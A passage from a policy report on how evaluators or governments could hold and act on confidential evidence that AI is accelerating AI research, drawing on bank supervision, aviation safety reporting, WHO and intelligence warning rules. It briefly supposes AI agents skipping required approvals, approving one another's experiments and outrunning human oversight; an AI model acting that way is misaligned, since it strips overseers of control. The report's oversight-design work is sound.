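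A British government review in 2012 recommended that banks base their answers on real transactions as far as possible. It also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's answer, because same-day publication had given struggling banks a reason to lie. This weakens the case for having AI companies publish their figures promptly. If a high figure would alarm the public or move a share price, a company may report it more honestly to a holder that keeps it confidential for a while.

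### Pilots who report themselves

Aviation has had more success at getting people to admit mistakes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend an American pilot's licence, set up a programme for reporting safety problems. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began running the system, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

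A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, fills in a form with a detachable strip for name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove the name, send the strip back as proof of filing, and add the anonymous account to a database that anyone can search.

If the FAA discovers the same mistake by other means, the pilot can produce the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if

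- the pilot filed the report within ten days
- the mistake was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years

In the model, the strip makes a person better off reporting candidly than staying silent. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. The hub would probably sit in NIST, because the standards agency works with companies without regulating them. It would require as little information as possible, let people reveal their names only to its staff, and cost $10–25 million a year. It would offer weaker immunity than the aviation system. Staff might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the FTC, though they would take steps to limit retribution against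 companies that came forward. After the FTC's demands for documents in October 2026, a company's lawyers would want stronger protection.

A voluntary reporting system would suit specific events, such as an AI agent skipping a required approval or someone switching off a monitoring tool. It couldn't measure how fast research is going, because a speed-up isn't a single event that someone can witness and report. Voluntary reports also can't show how common an event is. If reports of skipped approvals rise from 100 to 200, agents may be skipping twice as many, or staff may have become twice as willing to report them.

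Removing names would also protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but perhaps eight people know why a particular training run failed. Immunity covers only honest mistakes, so it would not protect a company that has deliberately understated its progress.

### Checking against other evidence

Records of compute and spending are the hardest to fake, because other companies hold matching ones. Cloud providers know how many chips they rented out, and auditors examine the accounts that investors see. A developer could still mislabel the work. To halve its reported figure for AI-run research, it could count the agents' experiments as human ones whenever a person had clicked "approve", without hiding any chips.

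Interviews are good at exposing false labels. An evaluator can ask several engineers separately to describe the last experiment they refused to approve. If none of them can remember one, the approvals probably mean little. Interviews are no better than surveys at producing a number. Engineers' answers would carry more weight if given under oath to Congress, because lying to Congress is a crime. Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

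Whistleblowers are probably the best protection against an outright lie. Suppose 200 employees know the true figure, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of exposing a false one. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 63%. If only ten people know, it falls to 5%. A company that restricts access to the figure to guard against spies therefore also makes lying about it safer, so a holder should want to know how many people have seen the true figure.

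The law could do more to encourage whistleblowers. California protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected breach of the law, and SB 53 makes the largest developers give their safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. But a company that understates how fast its research is going may not be breaking any law. A legal duty to report that speed accurately would make understating it illegal, so California would protect employees who reported it, whether they were safety researchers or finance analysts who knew the compute budget.

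Protection may not be enough for someone with a great deal to lose. An engineer's unsold shares may be worth millions, and Croxton and colleagues cite 2024 reports that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to discourage staff from speaking out. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, but only when these exceed $1 million. If whistleblowers under SB 53 were paid on the same terms, someone who exposed a single violation would get nothing, because the penalty for one violation cannot exceed $1 million.

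Outsiders can estimate acceleration without the developer's cooperation. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of public models as evidence about acceleration. According to the paper's full title, those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A more basic problem is that a company can keep its best model to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the strongest model in its August report, known only as Model 2.

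The choice of test would have mattered even to someone with access to Model 2. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's other models, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The company thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Anthropic published both results, but a developer that wanted its progress to look slow could have published only the index result.

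Outside estimates might even have misled a regulator in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A regulator that compared those estimates with Anthropic's private figure of nearly two times might have suspected the company of exaggerating.

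## Whether a secret holder acts on what it knows: bank supervision

An honest report from a developer achieves nothing if the holder doesn't act on it, and if the report is secret, outsiders may never find out. Bank supervision is a good place to look for this problem because American supervisors have been reading banks' confidential information since 1863, and after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published much of what its examiners had known and when.

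### The rating a bank may not reveal

Examiners read a bank's loan files, risk models and internal audits, and question its managers. They then send the bank a report on what it must fix. An ordinary finding is called a "matter requiring attention", and a more serious one a "matter requiring immediate attention". Examiners also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay people who want their money back) and sensitivity to market changes, together known as CAMELS. They give it an overall rating too, which isn't a simple average of the six. Supervisors generally take tougher action as ratings get worse, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

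All of this is confidential supervisory information, meaning what supervisors learn or conclude about a bank, which by law neither they nor the bank may freely disclose. Under the current rules of the OCC, which supervises national banks, an examination report is the OCC's property even in the bank's own files. The bank can show the report to its directors, lawyers and auditors, but needs permission to show it to most others. So a bank with the top rating can't advertise it. If it could, customers would soon suspect every bank that kept quiet of having a low rating, and keeping low ratings confidential would do little to hide them.

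This secrecy isn't meant to cover the bank's own business records. In a proposal to revise its rules, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan, where the copy that examiners receive would be confidential but the original on the bank's computers would not. A bank therefore couldn't keep bad news from its investors simply by giving it to a supervisor.

Legal advice has separate protection. A company that shows its lawyer's memo to an outsider usually loses the right to withhold it from people who sue the company. Since 2006, federal law has let a bank give its supervisors a privileged document and keep the privilege against everyone else. If a bank discovers fraud by its staff, it can give examiners its lawyers' full account without having to give it to customers who sue.

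### Candour, runs and lenient examiners

The OCC argues that supervision depends on candor between banks and examiners, and that both would hold back if they expected the public to read what they wrote. It also fears that disclosure could cause bank runs. A bank lends or invests most of the money that customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. If customers read that examiners are worried about a bank and rush to withdraw their money, the bank may have to sell assets at a loss, and those losses can put it in trouble even if it was sound before.

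The drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders can't see when a supervisor fails. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026) that the secrecy rules can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors." She was worried about examiners who treat banks unfairly. A bank treated unfairly at least knows it and can complain to the examiners' superiors. Lenient supervision is harder to discover, because the bank has no reason to complain and its depositors don't know about it. Even Bowman has accepted that much of this information should stay confidential (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

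### Thirty-one open findings

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from less than $60 billion in 2019 to $209 billion at the end of 2022, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). SVB had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Deposit insurance covered only 6% of its deposits, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

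The Fed's regional bank in San Francisco supervised SVB together with a California state agency. The table shows the main steps in that supervision, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated SVB 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| November 2021 | Reported six problems with how SVB managed liquidity, two of them requiring immediate attention |
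| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the overall rating to 3 and the liquidity rating to 2; began planning an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Reported a problem with SVB's models of interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, 12.5% of their balances |
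| March 2023 | Were still drafting the enforcement agreement when SVB failed |

The Federal Reserve (2023) reported that SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, triple the average for similar banks. Fifteen were more than a year old, and one that required "immediate attention" dated from June 2020. At least 13 concerned computer systems and data, while only one concerned interest-rate risk. In August 2022, five months after interest rates began to rise, examiners still rated SVB a 2 for sensitivity to market changes.

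On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost almost $2 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $40 billion the next day. The bank expected customers to request another $100 billion on March 10, and California closed it that day.

### Caution, rules, staffing and secrecy

Caution caused the clearest delay. In the autumn of 2021 the team considered rating the parent company's governance deficient, but officials decided they didn't yet have enough support for a downgrade, partly because a previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. The company got the deficient rating the following August. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff had also warned SVB to expect an enforcement agreement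 about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

The rules were partly to blame. In 2018 the Fed raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. American law also requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but SVB's official capital left out most of the losses on its bonds, so the bank looked healthy until the end and the requirement never took effect.

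Staffing also contributed. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The San Francisco Fed was approved in June 2021 for a team of 20 for SVB, but the team had only 15 full-time staff at the end of 2022.

Secrecy probably mattered less than any of these. Depositors couldn't see the 31 findings, but SVB's annual accounts for 2022 showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Few customers acted on this until March. Publishing the liquidity findings in 2021 might have forced SVB to fix the problems while interest rates were still low, or started the run sooner.

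Secrecy did protect the supervisors from awkward questions. Nobody outside could ask why an agreement planned in August was still a draft in March, because nobody outside knew about it. The Fed's Board in Washington did know, and it rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the SVB team's "superior ability". But the Board's staff had helped make the decisions they were grading. Giving a second reader full access is of little use if that reader shares responsibility for the mistake.

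### Arguing over the files

The Federal Reserve would normally have kept these documents secret, but it published more than two dozen of them. Its *Preface* (2023) to the review says that it made an exception because the events were so unusual. The preface also warns that the reviewers had only about six weeks and the benefit of hindsight.

People with access to the records still disagree about what went wrong. The 2023 review partly blamed a less assertive approach to supervision under a previous vice chair, Randal Quarles, but the law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the Fed's inspector general did not. The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, that staff supervising large banks look at financial indicators as well as future risks. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) complained that examinations had come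 to resemble management consulting and wanted examiners to concentrate on the risks that can cause a bank to fail.

Bowman commissioned another review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says that an outside firm, Starling, is leading it and that it is not meant to assign blame. When Bowman announced the first findings in September 2026, she said supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before SVB collapsed, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026). A month later she put the figure at nine months or more, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Both dates fit the files, which show serious liquidity findings 16 months before the collapse and serious governance findings nine months before.

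Warren and Waters doubt that the review is independent, because Starling has ties to Quarles. The worry is reasonable, but outsiders can compare Starling's conclusions with the documents. They can do so only because SVB failed publicly; otherwise, nobody outside would know how long its supervisors had hesitated.

### Naming the weak banks in 2009

Supervisors have sometimes published their conclusions about named banks while the banks were still open. In early 2009 investors couldn't tell which large American banks would survive the financial crisis. The Fed and other supervisors estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose over two years in a deeper recession, and on May 7 they published the results for every bank. Together the banks could lose about $600 billion, and ten of them needed another $75 billion of capital, including about $34 billion for Bank of America.

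No run followed. The banks raised most of the money from private investors, and the Treasury had promised beforehand to supply capital to any bank that couldn't. Only GMAC, a car-loan company that had become a bank holding company, needed the Treasury to cover its shortfall.

Economists at the New York Fed studied how share prices responded to stress test results. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, but not by how much. When the results came out, share prices did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors seemed to expect. They concluded that the information had helped calm the panic. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, also examined later tests. They found unusually large price movements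 and heavy trading around the announcements, especially for riskier banks, and no sign that outside analysts had stopped doing their own research.

These studies are good evidence that supervisors knew something investors didn't, but they can't show how much of the calm came from that information and how much from the Treasury's promise. European supervisors published bank-by-bank results in July 2010 and passed Ireland's two largest banks, but Ireland needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. Because the results were public, the test's weakness was obvious, which somewhat damaged the supervisors' reputation.

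In October 2025 the Fed proposed disclosing the test's models and how it designs the scenarios, according to testimony it published (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks and academics could then find mistakes in the models, but banks could also buy assets for which the models project low losses. An AI supervisor would face a harder version of this problem, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them.

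The most useful feature of the 2009 tests for AI is that every bank faced the same test and got its result on the same day. A bank couldn't choose a flattering measure, and its silence revealed nothing about its result. But supervisors also had the Treasury's money ready as a remedy. There would be no equivalent if a test showed that a developer could no longer oversee its AI agents.

### A hub for the world's largest banks

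A bank's own supervisor can do its job well and still miss a danger that involves several banks. Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, gives an example from the mid-2000s, when large banks were buying complex bonds and insuring them against default, a combination they considered risk-free. A few officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York Fed became curious and made a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer, and Hsu recalled that the totals were "eye-opening".

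Suppose ten banks each buy $3 billion of protection from an insurer that has $5 billion to pay claims. Each bank's supervisor sees an exposure that the insurer could cover. Only someone who adds up all ten exposures sees that the insurer has promised $30 billion.

During the 2008 crisis, supervisors from several countries began to build such tables together. They collected each bank's 20 largest exposures to other banks, other financial firms and ordinary companies, according to *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*. In 2013 this work moved to a new International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and expanded to the 50 largest.

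By October 2023 the Hub was collecting data on 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions, including more than 80% of those that regulators consider important to the whole world's financial system. The data cover what the banks have lent, how they fund themselves and what is on their balance sheets, and arrive monthly or quarterly through national authorities. The BIS describes the terms of access:

- Named staff at the banks' home supervisors receive confidential reports.
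- Named staff at some international institutions occasionally receive special reports with aggregated data, but only if all of the home supervisors agree.
- Nobody else may have the data.

A group of senior supervisors from the member authorities oversees the arrangement. The Hub belongs to no single country. It can't punish a bank, so banks have less to fear from it, but it also can't make a supervisor act on a report. The unanimity rule also lets one government stop a special report from reaching the International Monetary Fund. Hsu said the main benefit of the reports came less from the documents than from the questions and conversations needed to produce them, which the public can't judge.

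A similar hub for AI could help to separate real changes from local accidents. If one developer's AI agents suddenly used twice as much computing power, its government might suspect a badly written job, but it would suspect a broader cause if the same thing happened at four developers in three countries within a month. But most leading developers are in the United States and China. A hub with only two important members would offer little anonymity, and neither would have much reason to trust the other's figures without inspections.

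### Loosening the rules in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, American supervisors have been changing what examiners look for and what banks may reveal. In October 2025 the Fed published principles that tell examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks", those that could seriously weaken a bank. It then began reviewing its open findings to turn those that don't meet the new standard into non-binding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight* reports that Bowman told Congress in June 2026 that the Fed was also replacing subjective parts of the CAMELS ratings with clearer measures.

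In a July speech published by the BIS, Bowman concluded from SVB that "more findings do not equal better supervision." The list of 31 findings supports her, since a warning about liquidity is easy to overlook among a dozen about passwords and data. However, the May 2022 findings on SVB's board and internal audit were also about process, and they were among the best signs that nobody at the bank was managing its risks. A rule that discouraged such findings could have slowed the supervisors.

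The Fed is doing this with fewer people. Warren and Waters put the cut to its supervision and regulation staff at 30%. They also cite a Wall Street Journal report that Bowman removed examiners from their roles after bank executives complained to her. If the report is right, other examiners may hesitate to criticise a bank, and such hesitation was already part of the problem at SVB.

Regulators are also proposing to loosen the secrecy rules. In June, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed the first major update to its rules in about 30 years, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026). The proposal would let banks share supervisory information with some advisers and possible merger partners without asking first. In August, the OCC proposed six situations in which a bank wouldn't need permission, including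 merger talks and the hiring of a senior executive. Unlike the FDIC, the OCC would also remove its rule's warning about criminal prosecution, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. The OCC thinks the warning stops banks from sharing information they could lawfully share. Bowman has made a similar complaint on behalf of banks that want to warn one another of new kinds of fraud.

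These changes mostly help banks talk to their business partners. The OCC proposes releasing most records to the public on request once they are 25 years old, when disclosure is unlikely to hurt a bank or discourage frank discussion. Historians would benefit, but a liquidity warning from November 2021 would stay secret until 2046. The rule would be even less useful for AI, where a warning could be out of date within a year.

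Regulators have tightened one part of the system, the handling of sensitive exam data. After the breach of the comptroller's email, they decided to send and store less of the most sensitive material, review more of it at the bank, and tell banks about a compromise within 72 hours (Sanneh, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, July 2026). This approach is close to how METR worked at Anthropic.

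Bowman said early findings from the SVB review supported new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, 2026). In her November 30 testimony, she linked the review to a restructuring of the Fed's oversight (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

### What an AI supervisor would lack

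Bank supervisors had three advantages at SVB that no holder of acceleration evidence has today. One was that American banks report their deposits, loans and capital every quarter on standard forms. Libor showed that banks will skew answers that depend on judgement, but most of a balance sheet leaves less room for judgement. AI developers have no standard definition of an AI-run experiment, so a supervisor couldn't say with confidence that one company's figure was triple the average.

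The Fed's supervisors also had a team dedicated to SVB, with 15 full-time staff by the end of 2022, while METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The Fed can fine a bank, restrict its business and ban its executives from the industry. A government AI institute can do none of this to a developer, and the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model is only a proposal.

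Even with all these advantages, the supervisors took nine months after the liquidity findings to lower the bank's rating. If AI had doubled the speed of research, a developer would make as much progress in those nine months as it used to make in 18. A supervisor of AI developers would also have weaker evidence and better-paid opponents, so it would have more excuses to wait.

The bankers' case for secrecy applies only partly to AI. Candour matters at least as much, because so much of the evidence comes from conversations with engineers. The fear of runs is much less relevant, because a rumour can bring down a sound bank but can't make AI speed up a company's research. Such a rumour might make rivals race harder, which is a reason to be careful with details, but a holder of AI secrets can't claim that every disclosure risks destroying the company it supervises.

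The protection for lawyers' memos would be worth copying. Developers' lawyers probably write some of the frankest accounts of what went wrong when an AI agent misbehaves. The banking law covers only memos given to bank supervisors, so a developer that gave METR such a memo could have to give it to everyone suing over the incident. Congress could extend the protection to memos given to a public holder of acceleration evidence or to approved evaluators.

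Most important, a holder of AI evidence would need a deadline. After a serious finding, it might have 60 days to act or record its reasons for waiting. Those reasons would go to a reviewer who had full access to the evidence and had taken no part in the original decision. The reviewer couldn't force a good decision, but someone would have to sign the decision to wait. At SVB, a 60-day deadline for the liquidity findings would have fallen in early January 2022, more than two months before the Fed began to raise interest rates.

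## When the holder should warn governments or the public

A deadline would force a holder to decide, but most holders can do little on their own. Evaluators and government AI institutes can't order a developer to slow down, so they can act on the evidence only by warning a government that can intervene or by warning the public.

A warning can give people time to prevent harm. It can also frighten them needlessly, convince rivals that they are behind and must hurry, or reveal secrets the holder promised to keep. The developer might then end the holder's access to the evidence, leaving nobody to give the next warning.

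### When a warning is worth the risk

Suppose a holder suspects that a developer's research is about to speed up faster than its staff can oversee it. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If it is, a warning brings a benefit *B*, the harm it prevents minus any damage the warning itself does. If it isn't, the warning is a false alarm with a cost *C*. Warning is worthwhile on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that

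*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*).

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so the units can be anything.

Suppose the holder initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is real. It then finds that AI agents have begun approving one another's experiments, which it thinks is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 2 to 98 to 20 to 98, a probability of about 17%. A false public alarm would do a quarter as much harm as a true one would do good. A mistaken private notice to the government would do a tenth as much harm as a false public alarm, because few people would read it.

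| Who hears the warning | *C* | *B* | Threshold | Decision at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 | 4 | 20% | Stay silent |
| The government, in private | 0.1 | 4 | About 2% | Warn |

So the holder tells the government but not the public. The private threshold is 2.4% before rounding, so the holder had no reason to tell anyone until it found the new evidence.

The decision about whether to warn the public is close. If the holder judged the evidence to be 13 times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, instead of ten times, the probability of danger would be 21% and it should warn everyone. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by that much, but they would still agree about the private notice, which is the more useful result of the calculation.

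The two decisions also affect each other. If the government acts on the private notice, a public warning would do less good. If its remaining benefit were 1, the threshold for issuing it would rise to 50%. If officials do nothing, the benefit stays near 4 and the threshold near 20%. The holder therefore has to find out what happened to its notice, since officials can take months to act on bad news, as supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank.

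### Who decides what a false alarm costs

A developer would count a fall in its share price as a cost of a false alarm. If that raised *C* from 1 to 10, the threshold for a public warning would be 71%. A government racing against China might count any delay to its own companies as a cost. An evaluator would worry about losing access. That worry is partly legitimate, because an evaluator without access can't warn anyone again, but it is also a convenient excuse for keeping quiet.

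Legislators would do better to set the values in public, before a case arises. They could decide how many false alarms they would accept for each true one, without having to put a monetary value on a catastrophe. If a holder warns whenever the probability reaches 20%, its least certain warnings will be wrong four times out of five. Legislators who found that intolerable could choose 50%, where the least certain warnings would be wrong half the time, and accept that the holder would stay silent about some real dangers.

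False alarms also make later warnings less useful, because some people stop listening. If each false alarm reduces *B* by a fifth, three in a row would raise the public threshold from 20% to 24%, then 28%, then 33%. American tornado warnings provide some evidence for this effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Officials who receive private notices may also stop listening, so a 2% threshold for these notices would work only if the holder had few suspicions to report.

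Some successful warnings will look like false alarms. If a warning persuades a developer to restore human review and nothing bad happens, critics will say nothing would have happened anyway. A holder can partly protect itself by recording, before it issues the warning, what it would expect to see if the warning were wrong.

### How the WHO releases a state's secrets

The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced this problem for longer than anyone in AI. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Admitting to an outbreak can cost a country trade and tourism, so Article 11 limits what the WHO may do with the report. The WHO may use it to verify the event, assess it and offer help. Unless the state agrees, it may not make the information generally available to other states until at least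 one of these conditions holds:

- the WHO's director-general has determined that the event is an international emergency
- the WHO has confirmed evidence that the disease or contamination is spreading between countries
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out
- the travel or trade affected requires immediate international controls

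The WHO must consult the state concerned before telling other states about an event, but it doesn't need that state's consent. Once it has told other states, it may also tell the public if information about the event is already out and people need an authoritative, independent account.

The first two conditions concern how sure the WHO is, and the last two concern how much good a warning would do. They include much the same factors as the formula but don't require anyone to calculate a probability. A holder of acceleration evidence could have a similar list. It might keep a developer's figures from other governments until the same acceleration appeared at a second developer, or until it found that the first developer's safeguards were unlikely to work. The safeguards condition is more valuable because it can be met before any harm is done.

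Conditions for issuing a warning tend to be met late if they require confirmation. The WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January. In 2021, an independent panel that reviewed the pandemic recommended letting the WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval.

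### A duty to warn the target

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, makes warning the default for American intelligence agencies. It applies when an agency obtains "credible and specific" information that someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group. The agency must warn the intended victims, including foreigners, or the people responsible for protecting them. Officials who are unsure whether the information meets the standard should lean towards warning.

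A senior officer can waive the duty for listed reasons, such as when the victim already knows or when a warning would unduly endanger intelligence staff, sources or methods. The agency must record the decision. A private message to one target has a low *C*, so the directive sets a low threshold and makes exceptions where *C* is high.

In early March 2024, the American embassy in Moscow publicly told Americans to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for 48 hours. The United States also warned Russian officials privately, citing its duty to warn. Vladimir Putin dismissed Western warnings as provocation. On March 22, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. As far as anyone knows, the private warning did not expose a source, even though it went to a hostile government. The case also shows that a true warning achieves little when the recipient distrusts the sender.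 Washington would probably face the same problem if it warned Beijing about an AI developer.

Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies obey the directive. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, asked American agencies for records on whether they had known of a threat to him and warned him. Four agencies refused to say whether such records existed, and an appeals court upheld the refusals in 2021.

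Directive 191 covers threats such as planned killings, so it wouldn't apply to evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The holder could still copy the directive's default of warning, its short list of exceptions and its requirement that a named official sign each waiver.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a warning system specifically for AI. "Dual-use" capabilities are those that could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders, such as finding flaws in software. The system has three roles:

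1. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, report a capability.
2. A coordinator in the US government receives the reports and passes on the noteworthy ones.
3. Defenders, mostly government agencies and companies, analyse the danger and respond to it.

The design draws on how security researchers report software flaws, telling those who can fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. The goal is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. In one worked example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

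O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and either Congress or the president to name a lead agency for each type of danger. They found that nobody was clearly responsible for some of the newer dangers, particularly deception by AI and "model autonomy". This matters for evidence of acceleration because, while a report on a biological weapon would obviously go to the health department, no department is responsible for responding when AI begins to run a company's research.

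In interviews, many experts complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company may report everything if it fears punishment for silence, or too little if it fears legal trouble. If a coordinator has the staff to study 200 reports a year but receives 1,000, it will have to set most aside after a quick reading, possibly including the important one.

The US government has since built only parts of this system. The 2023 executive order behind the existing reporting duty is no longer in force. GOLD EAGLE, the new clearing house for software flaws, isn't designed to handle reports on what AI models can do. When AI companies made an alarming discovery in 2026, they had to deal with the government case by case.

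### Broken codes and a week of mixed messages

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some widely used encryption was mathematically weaker than people had thought. According to a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The government probably knew by October, since one source told Reuters that Anthropic had held back its cryptography research since that month at the NSA's request. If so, the government knew at least a month before the public did.

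*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the security researcher Soghoian (2026), describe what happened during the public stage.

| Date | What the public heard |
|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newest encryption standards, which outside cryptographers considered impractical |
| December 2 | The government announced that AI companies had disclosed other weaknesses privately, and eight technology companies backed its call to upgrade |
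| December 3 | NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, said it remained confident in the newest ones but named no weak algorithms |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their discoveries without naming algorithms or methods |

On December 2, a joint statement on the NSA's website said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which resists attacks by future quantum computers (*Feds*, Matishak and Martin 2026). These messages could both be true, because a danger can be serious without being imminent, but many people couldn't tell how worried to be. Bitcoin fell sharply. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked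 modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

Because officials wouldn't name the weak algorithms, specialists tried to guess them. Soghoian notes that one cryptographer studied which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred a possible attack on a widely used family of elliptic curves. Another heard from a source that one of those curves was broken. If they are right, withholding the name kept it from ordinary users for longer than from experts. Soghoian also fears that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that cost more and cause outages. Those who have seen the findings are apparently sworn to secrecy, so they can't correct the rumours.

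The attack methods, however, would help attackers directly, and nothing public suggests that they have leaked. Withholding them therefore seems right, but it is doubtful that withholding the name of what an attack threatens helps. Soghoian would brief outside cryptographers, let them speak, and have NIST instead of the NSA represent the government. A holder of acceleration evidence could similarly say that AI agents at a developer now choose most experiments, without explaining how the developer trained them.

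The comparison is limited because anyone running a website could respond to the December warning by upgrading its encryption. Most of the public would have no similar technical fix if a company's research were speeding up, and could respond only through politics. A public warning would therefore be less useful unless it included something for legislators or customers to do.

### What telling the government cost the companies

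The formula was based on the assumption that a private notice caused little disruption, but the companies may no longer think so. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had lost nearly two months as a result. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements.

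In the worked example, where a true warning has a benefit of 4, the holder should tell the government only if the harm from a false alarm would be less than about 0.8. A developer that expected a false alarm to halt its research for months might put the harm above that and say nothing. Its calculation would leave out most of the benefit to other people, so a legal duty to report may be necessary. The government could also reduce the harm by promising to use a notice only for its stated purpose and to lift any restriction by a fixed date unless it could justify an extension.

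The case for a pause is stronger in cryptography than in most fields because any new discovery may be usable as a weapon. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the same mathematics. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

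A private warning should go to at least two offices with different interests, such as the Commerce Department's AI institute and a congressional committee, so that neither can suppress it alone. The NSA, for example, can benefit when a weakness stays secret, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these particular weaknesses, and nobody without access to classified information can answer. Defence officials eager for better models would have a similar conflict of interest over evidence of acceleration.

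### Ninety-two days in Australia

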